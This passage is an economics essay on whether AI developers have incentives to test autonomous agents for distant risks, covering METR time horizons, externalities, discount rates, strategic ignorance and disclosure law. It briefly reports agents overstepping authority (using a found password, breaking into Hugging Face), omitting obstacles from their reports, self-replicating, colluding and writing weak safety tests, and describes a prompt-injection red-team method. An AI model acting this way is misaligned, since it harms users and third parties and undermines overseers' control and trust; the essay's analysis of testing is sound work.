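# Incentives to test for the risks of highly autonomous AI agents before such agents are in common use

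## What it means to test for agents that are not yet common

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Companies that build agents test them for dangers before selling them, which takes staff time and computing power and sometimes delays the release. A company has an obvious reason to find faults that customers would otherwise meet every day. It is much less clear what the company gains by looking for faults in agents that hardly anyone outside it uses yet, especially if the worst failures would harm people who aren't its customers. The question is whether developers have enough incentive to test early, and what would give them more.

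### Agents, and the tests for them

Researchers have no agreed line between agents and other software. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the difference as one of degree. The report describes a system as more agentic the more complex its goals and its surroundings are, the more it plans and adapts by itself, and the more directly it acts. A system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion after one general instruction scores high on all four counts, while a chatbot that advises a human hacker scores low. A highly autonomous agent is near the upper end of this scale. It pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, for long periods without a person approving each step.

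A company might give a coding agent access to its billing software, tell it to move everything to a new database, and come back a week later.

A capability evaluation of this agent tests what it can do. Testers might build a mock-up of the company's network, order the agent to break into the payroll server, and count the successes. An agent can be very good at breaking in and still never do it unasked, so a propensity test looks at what the agent tends to do when it has the choice. The testers would assign the ordinary billing job, leave an administrator's password in an old file, make the permitted route slow, and watch what the agent does.

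It can be hard to tell whether a test result reflects a mistake or a habit. An agent that wipes a table of invoices may be clumsy, or it may habitually remove whatever blocks its task. Testers can check how it handles deletions in other settings. Clumsiness is a poor explanation if the agent handles them competently there, especially when it has reason to think someone is watching.

Red teaming is a deliberate search for ways a system can fail or do harm, so that engineers can fix the faults. The name comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. A red teamer might plant a line in a bug report telling the coding agent to email the customer list to an outside address, reword it forty times until the agent obeys, and give the engineers the wording that worked. Red teamers also use methods from both other sorts of test, so in practice the terms overlap in meaning. NPR's *This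 is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* adds that some evaluators assess the company's safety procedures as well as its models.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any customer has it. If the billing software belongs to the company that built the agent, the agent may do the whole week's work months before it goes on sale.

### Two things called "long-horizon"

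A "long-horizon risk" may be a danger that lies years ahead, or a danger from agents that work on long tasks. Spending a testing budget on one is very different from spending it on the other. A distant threat is a danger that depends on agents more capable or more independent than those in common commercial use. A system's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A coding agent that ruins a database on the fifth day of a job is working on a long task, but the danger could be a present one. A future agent that needed ten seconds to talk another agent into shutting down a power station would be a distant threat, even though the task is very short.

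The usual measurements of task horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models and says "time horizon" for the same thing. Its staff proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a person needs time t, the fitted chance that the agent succeeds has the form

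p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% task horizon and β is a measure of how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8, which gives t = h / 4^(1/β). With β equal to 1, an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks reaches 80% only on two-hour ones.

By early 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the most capable agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR could only guess how long a person would need for many of them. In May METR added a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable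 on its current tasks. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still did worse on work that required judgment.

The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in those human times were as large as the typical difference between two people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI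 systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

METR warns that a task horizon is also not the length of time an agent can run alone. A customer can leave an agent with a two-hour horizon running for a week, and it will complete many short jobs, or fail at a long one and carry on. According to METR's figures, GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a hundred-step job about 37 times in 100. Because an agent can do damage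 without succeeding at its task, anyone assessing the harm it might do has to consider how long it runs unattended as well as its task horizon.

### Where the commercial line stands

In 2024, Toner and colleagues judged AI agents "not particularly useful". At their workshop, they asked an agent to reserve a book at a Washington library, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

The line has since moved a long way. By November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the company placed the model at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a law requires safeguards or a halt. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the passage and OpenAI's finding that the model also meets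 the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Customers can therefore already buy a model that its maker regards as a serious help in building AI, though this does not establish whether the model can do a week of unsupervised work well.

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its own use of agents. Its *Research acceleration* puts the agents' success rate in October at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The Russian technology article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно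 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays further figures from the company. Daily agent work per researcher rose from half of an eight-hour workday to 5.7 such workdays. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen. These are the company's own estimates, and OpenAI concedes that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

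Agents can handle only shorter tasks if they must succeed more than half the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents inside AI companies complete real tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting upwards for vague instructions and broken tools. By Naam's reckoning, estimates built on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a factor of three or four, though the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general capability score rather than measured directly. Naam seems to be right at least that the published record does not support claims that agents can reliably work for a week on one open-ended goal,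 even in the companies with the best models and the cheapest access to them.

But those companies run the agents anyway, and they run models that nobody else has. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's account covers three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The first had finished about three months before METR published in early November. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. METR's broader estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, is more careful but hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent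 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

This holds whether or not the productivity figures are accurate, because staff already use the models daily while customers do not have them. A developer that waits to look for an agent's faults until the agent is nearly ready for sale may already have been exposed to those faults for months, and so may anyone whose computers the agent can reach.

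### Five faults, and who would notice them

Shopping agents are the easy case, because self-interest is enough to make a developer test for hijackings that customers notice. Suppose a customer asks for running shoes, but the agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and buys gift cards for a thief. The customer sees the charge, complains and wants the money back. Some hijackings are harder to notice. If a hidden instruction steers the agent towards a more expensive pair of shoes, the customer still receives shoes and may not realize anything went wrong.

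If an agent exceeded its authority during a week of unattended work, customers would notice some of the faults and miss others. Suppose the coding agent finds the administrator's password and uses it. The customer would notice if it then broke the payroll system, but if it finished the billing job early, the customer would be pleased and could miss the misuse. The customer depends largely on the agent's own report of what it did, and OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of such reports. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can hide mistakes that people must fix. This kind of overreach has already happened in testing, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

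A customer whose agent finishes the job would probably not notice if it also copied itself to other machines. The copy would sit on a server owned by someone else, who has no contract with the developer and may not know whom to complain to. Testers looked for this ability well before there was a market to demand such tests. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later grew, test the model for autonomous replication, the ability to gather resources and copy itself without human help. The testers found it ineffective at this. No product of the time could have done it either. The best-known agents of 2023, open-source projects such as AutoGPT, mostly got stuck.

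For agents that carry out AI research, the main customer is the developer. Its researchers would notice code that crashes, but they might well not notice that an agent had set up a training run slightly wrong or written a weak safety test for its own successor. Outside customers would encounter the result only through the next model. For now, agents' limited ability restrains this danger. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged in its November update that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who reads METR's study of his company as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He adds that METR thinks the pace could quicken further by default.

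Failures that arise only among many agents are the hardest for a customer to see. Toner and colleagues list collusion between agents as one possibility. Suppose that ten thousand agents, each buying for a different household, settle into a pattern that empties a small supplier's stock every night. Each household's records would look normal, and a test of one agent alone would find no fault. Testing a group of agents is harder than testing one because, as Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR, each step from a model to a system to a group of systems adds sources of variation. Some of OpenAI's researchers run sixteen agents at a time, which few households do, so a developer could well encounter this kind of failure long before any one customer had enough agents to produce it.

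## Why a test is worth more to society than to the firm

The supplier whose stock ten thousand shopping agents empty every night would gladly have paid someone to catch the problem beforehand. It had no way to do so, because it has never dealt with the developer and did not know the danger existed. When the developer decides whether to run a test, it therefore counts only the part of the benefit that reaches its own accounts. The argument that developers will test too little for distant threats has four premises:

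1. A firm pays for a test only up to what the test is worth to the firm.
2. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the firm.
3. Rivals can use much of what a test reveals without paying for it.
4. The benefit of testing for a distant threat is late and uncertain.

If all four hold, firms will skip some tests whose benefit to society exceeds their cost, even if nobody at those firms is careless. But some of the tests that firms turn down are a waste of money, so it helps to work through the argument with numbers.

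### A $20 million test

The value of a test to whoever pays for it is roughly

value = (chance the hazard is real) × (chance the test finds it and engineers fix it) × (harm) × (share of the harm the payer bears) ÷ (1 + r)^t

where t is the number of years until the harm and r is the payer's discount rate. Discounting means treating a later gain as worth less than the same gain today. At a rate of 20% a year, $1.20 next year is worth $1 now.

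Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that the next generation of agents has a fault that will do $100 billion of damage three years from now, and that a test has a 20% chance of catching it in time. The test then prevents an expected $200 million of damage. Society bears all of the harm, so at a 3% discount rate the test is worth about $183 million to it. The developer bears 5% of the harm and discounts at 20%, so the test is worth about $5.8 million to the developer. If the test costs $20 million, the developer declines it, although the benefit to society would be about nine times the cost.

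Changing one figure at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Worth to society | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $183 million | $5.8 million |
| The firm discounts at 3% | $183 million | $9.2 million |
| The firm bears all the harm | $183 million | $116 million |
| The harm is ten years away | $149 million | $1.6 million |
| The test has only a 2% chance of working | $18 million | $0.6 million |

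The firm would run the test if it bore all the harm, but not if it only became as patient as society. Liability law is one way to raise the firm's share of the harm. When the harm is distant, however, impatience alone can prevent the test. A firm that bore all the harm and discounted at 20% would still decline the test if the damage were thirteen years away.

With only a 2% chance of working, the test isn't worth its cost to society either. Its value to the firm differs from its value to society because the two bear different shares of the harm and use different discount rates. The uncertainty in the fourth premise does not by itself create a difference, since both multiply by the same two probabilities.

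The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the whole economy. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he estimates the best level of spending by multiplying the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of a life relative to a year's consumption. Cautious figures for the three (0.01, 1% and 180) suggest spending about 1.8% of GDP. In 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, with no weight on future generations. But in a third of the simulations the best level was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. The results also depend on the ranges Jones chose, such as an extinction risk of 0 to 2%, and they cover every way of reducing the risk, not only testing.

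*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives a still larger estimate. A planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. Because the calculation assumes that this spending would remove the risk entirely, it estimates the value of complete safety, which no test can deliver.

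### Who bears the harm, and who learns from the test

The developer's share is low in the example because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people using AI systems to make sexual images of someone without consent, where much of the harm falls on the victim. It adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An agent that quietly copies itself to a stranger's server could do harm that has all three properties. Jones calls the externalities of AI companies' actions "huge" and thinks that, without intervention, the outcome could almost certainly be changed to make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

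The problem is most extreme for risks of human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats an older argument that these risks are market failures because an individual who invests in reducing them gets no perceptible benefit.

The premise about rivals rests on the idea of a public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain that a public good is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can exclude them. A stable climate is the standard example. The knowledge that safety research produces often comes close to being a public good, though the staff and computing power needed to produce it do not. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that such research has high upfront fixed costs and large spillovers, the usual reasons for funding it with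 public grants. For example, a team might spend a year building a realistic mock-up of a company's network, and a rival could then copy the published design in a week.

Suppose four rivals each have an agent with the same fault and the same potential for damage. If the developer publishes its finding and they all fix the fault, the test is worth about $915 million to society, but its value to the developer is still $5.8 million.

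The developer may even skip a test that would pay for itself. If the test costs $4 million, running it leaves the developer $1.8 million ahead. But if the developer thinks the chance that a rival will run the same test and publish the result in time is above about 31%, it does better to wait. This is free-riding, and if all five companies reason the same way, none of them runs the test.

A developer can keep its test results secret, so rivals don't always get to use them. Secrecy still adds little to the developer's incentive to test. It stops rivals from saving money at the developer's expense, but the developer earns nothing from the harm its results could have helped them avoid. The developer gains only if a rival's failure sends it customers, which is a poor reason to favor secrecy.

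Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish public goods by how contributions add up. A new method of testing is what they call a "single best-shot" good, since one team's success can serve everyone. Protection from dangerous agents looks more like a "weakest link" good, which depends on the least careful contributor, so a developer that tests thoroughly may still suffer from an agent that someone else didn't test. But they warn that talk of a global public good can dilute the responsibility of the few companies that build the most capable systems.

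### The price of waiting

The test in the example would be worth far less than $20 million to the developer even if a discount rate of 20% is too high. At 15% it would be worth $6.6 million. Companies often demand much more from an investment than it costs them to raise the money. On a 2014 call with investors, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at about 9 or 9.5% and its minimum return at 15%. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected such statements from many companies and found large gaps between the two rates, which affect how much firms invest. Firms are also slow to revise the returns they demand. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the change at a quarter of a percentage point for each point of change in the cost of capital.

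Evidence from medicine suggests that firms avoid research with a distant payoff. *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compared cancer treatments whose trials take different lengths of time. Trials are shorter for late-stage cancer because researchers can see sooner whether patients live longer. Private research was skewed towards these shorter projects and away from early-stage treatment and prevention, and patients appear to have lost many years of life as a result. Patents explain some of this, since a long trial uses up years of protection before the drug goes on sale. AI tests don't use up patent protection in this way, so although the cancer results show that delay can deter firms, they don't show how much it would deter an AI developer.

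Society also discounts the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that the risk of human extinction makes people more impatient, because they have less reason to save for a future that may not come. Over three years, this has little effect on the example. If a 1% annual risk of extinction raised society's discount rate from 3% to 4%, the test would still be worth about $178 million.

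### A market that does pay for safety

Markets give firms reason to do some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI supply chain in which some firms spend more on safety than is good for their joint profits. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which build it into their products. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, suffers the embarrassment or pays the fine.

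The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee. Next, each agency decides how much safety training to add using its own data, some of which may come from red teaming. Finally the agencies decide how much to sell. Everyone looks ahead to the later moves, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from sales. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

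c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's own. The cost that remains with a perfectly trained model is a, and b is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.

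A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take bookings from its competitors. Each agency counts the bookings it wins but ignores those the others lose, so together they spend more on safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. By Tsoy's formulas, five agencies whose products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, with β set to 1, aim for about 1.5 times the profit-maximising amount of training. That is still about 3% less than would be best if travellers' gains from the services were also counted, though fiercer competition can push spending above that level too.

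One round of the provider's training improves every agency's chatbot, but the provider earns money from this only through fees, and bargaining leaves it with only part of what the training is worth. Suppose that it captures half the surplus, charges flat subscriptions and has a ρ of one half. As long as the agencies still add some training of their own, the provider does about a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would together pay for more, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy concludes only that the provider *may* invest too little, because strong competition among the agencies can raise its spending. Shifting some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes on the cost.

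Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks and confines the model to lower-impact errors, which greatly limits how well it applies to distant threats. The agencies in the model pay for safety because accidents cost them money, an amount represented by b. But a customer whose agent finishes its job and also copies itself to someone else's server may lose nothing. If b is zero, the formulas imply that neither the agencies nor the provider invests anything beyond the baseline. This takes the model further than Tsoy does, but it shows how heavily the result depends on customers bearing the cost of accidents. The model also assumes that accidents rise in proportion to use and fall smoothly as training data accumulate, which may not be true of a single large catastrophe. Finally, a provider whose agent isn't on sale yet has no customers to bargain with.

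So the market may deal well enough with the shopping agent that buys gift cards for a thief. Tsoy's results give no reason to expect the market to pay for tests of distant threats, but they do not prove that it won't.

### Reasons a firm might test anyway

A firm may pay more than a test's private value because its founders and employees have motives of their own. No customer had asked for the test of GPT-4's ability to replicate itself, for instance. In the $20 million example, the people in charge would buy the test if they counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as 13 cents of harm to the firm. For a harm ten years away, they would have to count each dollar as 60 cents at the firm's discount rate but only 9 cents at society's, so the decision depends heavily on whether the founders or the finance department choose the rate.

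This seems a serious objection, and it may well explain some of the testing that developers do. But worried people can still decide to continue. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that AI executives and researchers fear they are moving too fast but have powerful incentives not to slow down, since those at each company can tell themselves that theirs is safer than the others. A founder who believes this might spend the $20 million on staying ahead.

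Reputation could make the developer's share of the harm much larger than 5%. If investigators traced a $100 billion disaster to a company worth $50 billion, the company might lose everything, which would be half of the harm. The test would then be worth about $58 million to the company, so it would buy the test. However, a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the harm were $10 trillion, the same test would be worth about $18 billion to society but still only $58 million to the company, which would turn down a more thorough version costing $100 million. Reputation therefore gives a company a reason to do some testing for the largest catastrophes, but far too little. The effect of reputation also depends on people knowing whom to blame. Tsoy assumes that the provider suffers no loss of reputation because responsibility is hard to assign when other firms train and deploy the model in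 their own ways.

Hiring might also give companies a reason to test. Researchers who worry about autonomous agents may prefer an employer that tests for the dangers, and if a testing programme keeps a few researchers who are hard to replace from leaving, it could pay for itself without preventing any harm. But job candidates can see that a company has announced a test much more easily than they can see how thorough the test was, so this incentive favours tests that make a good impression.

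Testing also teaches the tester things that rivals can't learn from a report. Engineers who watch an agent lose track of a week-long job may learn how to build a better one. In the example, this knowledge would have to be worth about $14 million to make up the difference between the test's price and its value to the firm. That is plausible for a test of whether an agent can finish long jobs, which the developer would want to know anyway, but less plausible for a test of whether the agent would collude with a competitor's agents. Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety research also advances capabilities, but they list testing protocols among the parts that are clearly separable from such advances. When a test does produce commercially valuable knowledge, the developer has more reason to keep the results to itself.

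The premise that the benefit of testing comes late is weakest when the developer is the first user of its own agents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an internal agent has a 5% chance of ruining $1 billion of training runs within six months, and that the company would bear 90% of the loss. A test with a 20% chance of catching the fault is worth $8.2 million to the company and $9.9 million to society. The argument that companies test too little largely fails for this kind of fault, because the company has nearly as much reason to test as society does.

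That reason doesn't apply to everything an internal agent can do. During a test, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into computers belonging to another company, Hugging Face. The reason also doesn't apply to faults that the developer would probably miss, such as a weak safety test that an agent wrote for its successor.

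## Why a firm may prefer not to know

In the examples so far, every test was worth something to the developer, even if only $0.6 million against a price of $20 million. A developer that turns down such a test is showing ordinary neglect, since it would like the answer and would accept the test if somebody else paid. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to find something out because knowing it would leave the developer worse off. A developer with this motive would decline even a free test.

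A developer may prefer not to know whether its agents are dangerous, because regulators, customers and courts treat a company that knew of a danger differently from one that didn't. By contrast, free information can't hurt a person whose decisions concern nobody else, because that person can carry on as though they hadn't learned it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would slowly do $200 million of damage to strangers. A free test would be certain to reveal the fault, and fixing it would cost $30 million in work and delay. If the developer doesn't test, the victims of a fault have only a 2% chance of proving that its agent was responsible, so it expects to pay $0.4 million. If it tests, finds the fault and sells the agent anyway, the victims can obtain the test report and have a 50% chance of winning, so it expects to pay $100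 million. It would therefore fix any fault it found, which gives testing an expected cost of $3 million. Testing leaves the developer $2.6 million worse off on average, although it is worth $17 million to society.

A secret test would cost the developer nothing beyond the price of testing, because the developer could still sell the faulty agent and face the same 2% chance as before. The added cost comes from the report. A subsidy that covers the price of testing can get a firm to test if it has merely neglected to, but this developer would want another $2.6 million before it agreed.

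### Chemicals that nobody tested

The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American courts had made ignorance the rational choice for most makers of chemicals. A person who blames a product for her cancer must prove that it more likely than not caused the disease. That takes scientific research on the product, and the cancer may appear decades after the exposure. Science cannot answer some of the relevant questions, such as whether a result in rats carries over exactly to people, but many are unanswered only because nobody ran the tests. Courts made victims bear the burden of both kinds of missing knowledge.

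A manufacturer that has done no research is fairly safe from liability, because victims and governments seldom do the research themselves. If a manufacturer looks for a long-term hazard and finds one, its research becomes the plaintiffs' best evidence. Some courts protect manufacturers whose testing was as thorough as the science of the day allowed. But plaintiffs can usually sue elsewhere, and a manufacturer whose testing falls slightly short loses the protection and has its own bad results used against it in court.

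Regulation could make this worse. A company that gave the US Environmental Protection Agency a bad result could expect demands for more tests or limits on sales, while a company that hadn't tested had no results to report. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004), citing the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, adds that if rats stay healthy, a study shows only that the substance didn't cause a few diseases when they took it in one particular way. But a study in which rats get cancer is bad news immediately, even if it is uncertain whether the substance harms people.

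Wagner's main evidence of how little testing took place is a 1984 study by the US National Research Council. It found no toxicity information for about 80% of 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce, and too little for a full health assessment of any of them. Drugs and pesticides generally had to be tested before sale, and the share with no information was lower, at 25% for drugs and their ingredients and 38% for pesticides. Wagner also examined 43 chemicals herself and found that mentions in patents typically outnumbered toxicity studies by between ten and a thousand to one. Patent activity had almost no correlation (0.09) with long-term animal studies.

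These figures fit neglect about as well as they fit strategic ignorance. A manufacturer that neither expected to gain from a test nor feared its results would also have skipped it. The Council found that people mostly ran the cheap, quick tests, which suggests that cost mattered a good deal. Wagner concedes that the 43 chemicals were not a random sample, that manufacturers may have financed university research or kept their own studies secret, and that nobody can prove that liability rules caused the gaps.

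The behaviour of particular companies is better evidence of motive. A.H. Robins made the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Wagner cites a Kansas court's finding that the company commissioned studies of the device and dropped or concealed them when the results were unfavourable. The cost of research alone doesn't explain dropping a study because its early results are unfavourable. Manufacturers also had reason to fear false alarms. Lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, rose after a 1979 study suggested a link with birth defects. The drug left the market in 1983, although scientists came to think it was at most a weak cause of birth defects.

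But ignorance wasn't always safe. In one Bendectin case, a Texas jury awarded $33.75 million, most of it in punitive damages, despite weak evidence that the drug had caused the injury. The judge later halved the punitive damages. Jurors had spent more time on the company's poor research than on any other evidence. Wagner thinks juries in such cases were bending the rules on causation to punish companies for not testing properly. If so, choosing ignorance was riskier for manufacturers than her main argument implies.

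### Making ignorance more expensive

In 1997, Wagner proposed that a manufacturer that hadn't done minimal testing, perhaps one or two short laboratory studies, should have to prove that its product did *not* cause the plaintiff's illness. If it had done that testing, the plaintiff would bear the burden of proof. A manufacturer that completed a full set of tests, published them and showed a low risk would be immune from lawsuits, even if later research found harm. She suggested a grace period of five to ten years so that companies could catch up.

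In the free-test example, the developer declined the test because its victims had only a 2% chance of winning. If Wagner's rule raised that chance above 15%, the developer would expect to lose more from an untested agent than the $3 million it expects to lose by testing, so it would take the test.

Wagner admits that after a bad result in a minimal test, the manufacturer would have little legal reason to investigate further, since plaintiffs would still need much stronger evidence to win. She accepts this because a more demanding standard would be hard to define clearly. Another legal scholar, Richard Pierce, objected that there is no natural limit to the testing that could add to our understanding of a substance.

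Wagner's 2004 article deals more with secrecy. She would stop companies from treating health and safety information as a trade secret, and would make rivals who benefit from it compensate the company that produced it. A less drastic version would make companies justify each claim of confidentiality in advance and let the claim expire after perhaps seven years. She would also require more people to report harmful effects, including scientists who had signed nondisclosure contracts. She would make researchers state whether a sponsor controlled what they could publish, and would penalize companies that used legal procedures to harass scientists. She also calls for standard information requirements, incentives to produce information and subsidies for government research.

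Measures against secrecy could backfire without a requirement to test. If a company has to hand over everything it learns but doesn't have to test its agents, it has one more reason not to test them.

### When a duty to disclose reduces learning

The economists Polinsky and Shavell modelled this trade-off in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). A firm initially doesn't know how much harm its product will do to customers, and it decides whether to pay to find out. If it does, the law either requires it to publish the result or lets it keep quiet. The firm then sets its price, and customers buy if the product is worth more to them than the price plus the harm they expect.

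When disclosure is optional, firms publish good test results and hide bad ones. Customers know this, so they think worse of a silent firm than of an average one. But they can't assume the worst, because they can't tell a firm that hid bad results from one that never tested.

Write π(h) for a firm's profit when customers expect harm h, E for an average over the possible levels of harm, and H for the harm that customers expect from a silent firm. The test is then worth

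E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm if it must disclose, and

E[max(π(h), π(H))] − π(H)

if it need not. The value is always higher when disclosure is optional. A firm that gets bad news earns more because it can hide it, and a firm that doesn't test earns less because customers suspect it of hiding something.

An example adapted from Polinsky and Shavell shows how this can decide whether anyone tests. It is scaled up here to 1,000 customers, and the product is changed to an AI agent that costs nothing to produce. The agent is worth $5,000 to each of 900 customers and $7,000 to each of the other 100. There is a 25% chance that it will do each customer $4,000 of harm and a 75% chance that it will do $6,000, so the expected harm is $5,500 per customer. Testing costs $200,000 for half the firms and $1 million for the rest.

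Suppose first that firms must disclose test results. Without a test, the firm can sell its agent only to the 100 keenest customers, at $1,500 each, and earns $150,000. If a test brings good news, it can sell to all 1,000 customers at $1,000 each and earn $1 million. If the news is bad, it sells to the keenest 100 at $1,000 each and earns $100,000. With a test, the firm earns $325,000 on average, $175,000 more than without one, but nobody runs the test.

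Now suppose disclosure is optional and the firms with cheap tests run them. Of eight firms, four don't test, three get bad news and one gets good news. The seven without good news stay silent, and the average harm from their agents is $5,714. Customers therefore pay a silent firm slightly less than they would pay an untested firm under mandatory disclosure.

| | Disclosure required | Disclosure optional |
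|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | $150,000 | $128,600 |
| Average profit with a test, before its cost | $325,000 | $346,400 |
| Value of the test to the firm | $175,000 | about $218,000 |
| Firms with a $200,000 test | don't run it | run it |

In this example, optional disclosure is better for society by about $12,500 per firm because some customers learn that an agent is safe enough to buy. But if the chance of the lower harm is 80% instead of 25%, firms with cheap tests run them under either rule. The only effect of optional disclosure is then to let firms with bad test results sell agents that do $6,000 of harm to customers who value them at $5,000, so mandatory disclosure is better by $90,000 per firm. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for distinguishing the two situations.

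These examples assume that firms aren't liable for harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care in making the product than the law requires. In the model, firms find it cheapest to take the required care, so they owe nothing. Customers still bear the harm, and the results are the same as before.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Customers know that they will be fully compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and the disclosure rule stops mattering. The firm still has a reason to test, because it can set its price to reflect the harm it expects to pay for. But in the first example the test is again worth only $175,000, so no firm buys it. Strict liability keeps mandatory disclosure from discouraging firms from learning about risks, but it doesn't guarantee that they learn enough.

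Strict liability also works only if victims can collect damages, and a company faces little liability in practice for harm that nobody can trace to it. Wagner had criticised an earlier argument of Shavell's, that strict liability leads firms to learn the right amount about risk, for assuming that victims had other ways of getting the evidence they need.

Polinsky and Shavell's model doesn't by itself produce strategic ignorance in the strong sense, where a firm refuses even a free test, because knowledge always has some value to the firms in the model. But suppose that bad news also costs the firm $250,000 in delays, new safeguards and lawyers. With a 75% chance of bad news, the expected cost is $187,500. Under mandatory disclosure, this lowers the value of the test from $175,000 to minus $12,500, so the firm would refuse the test even if it were free.

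### How far agents resemble chemicals

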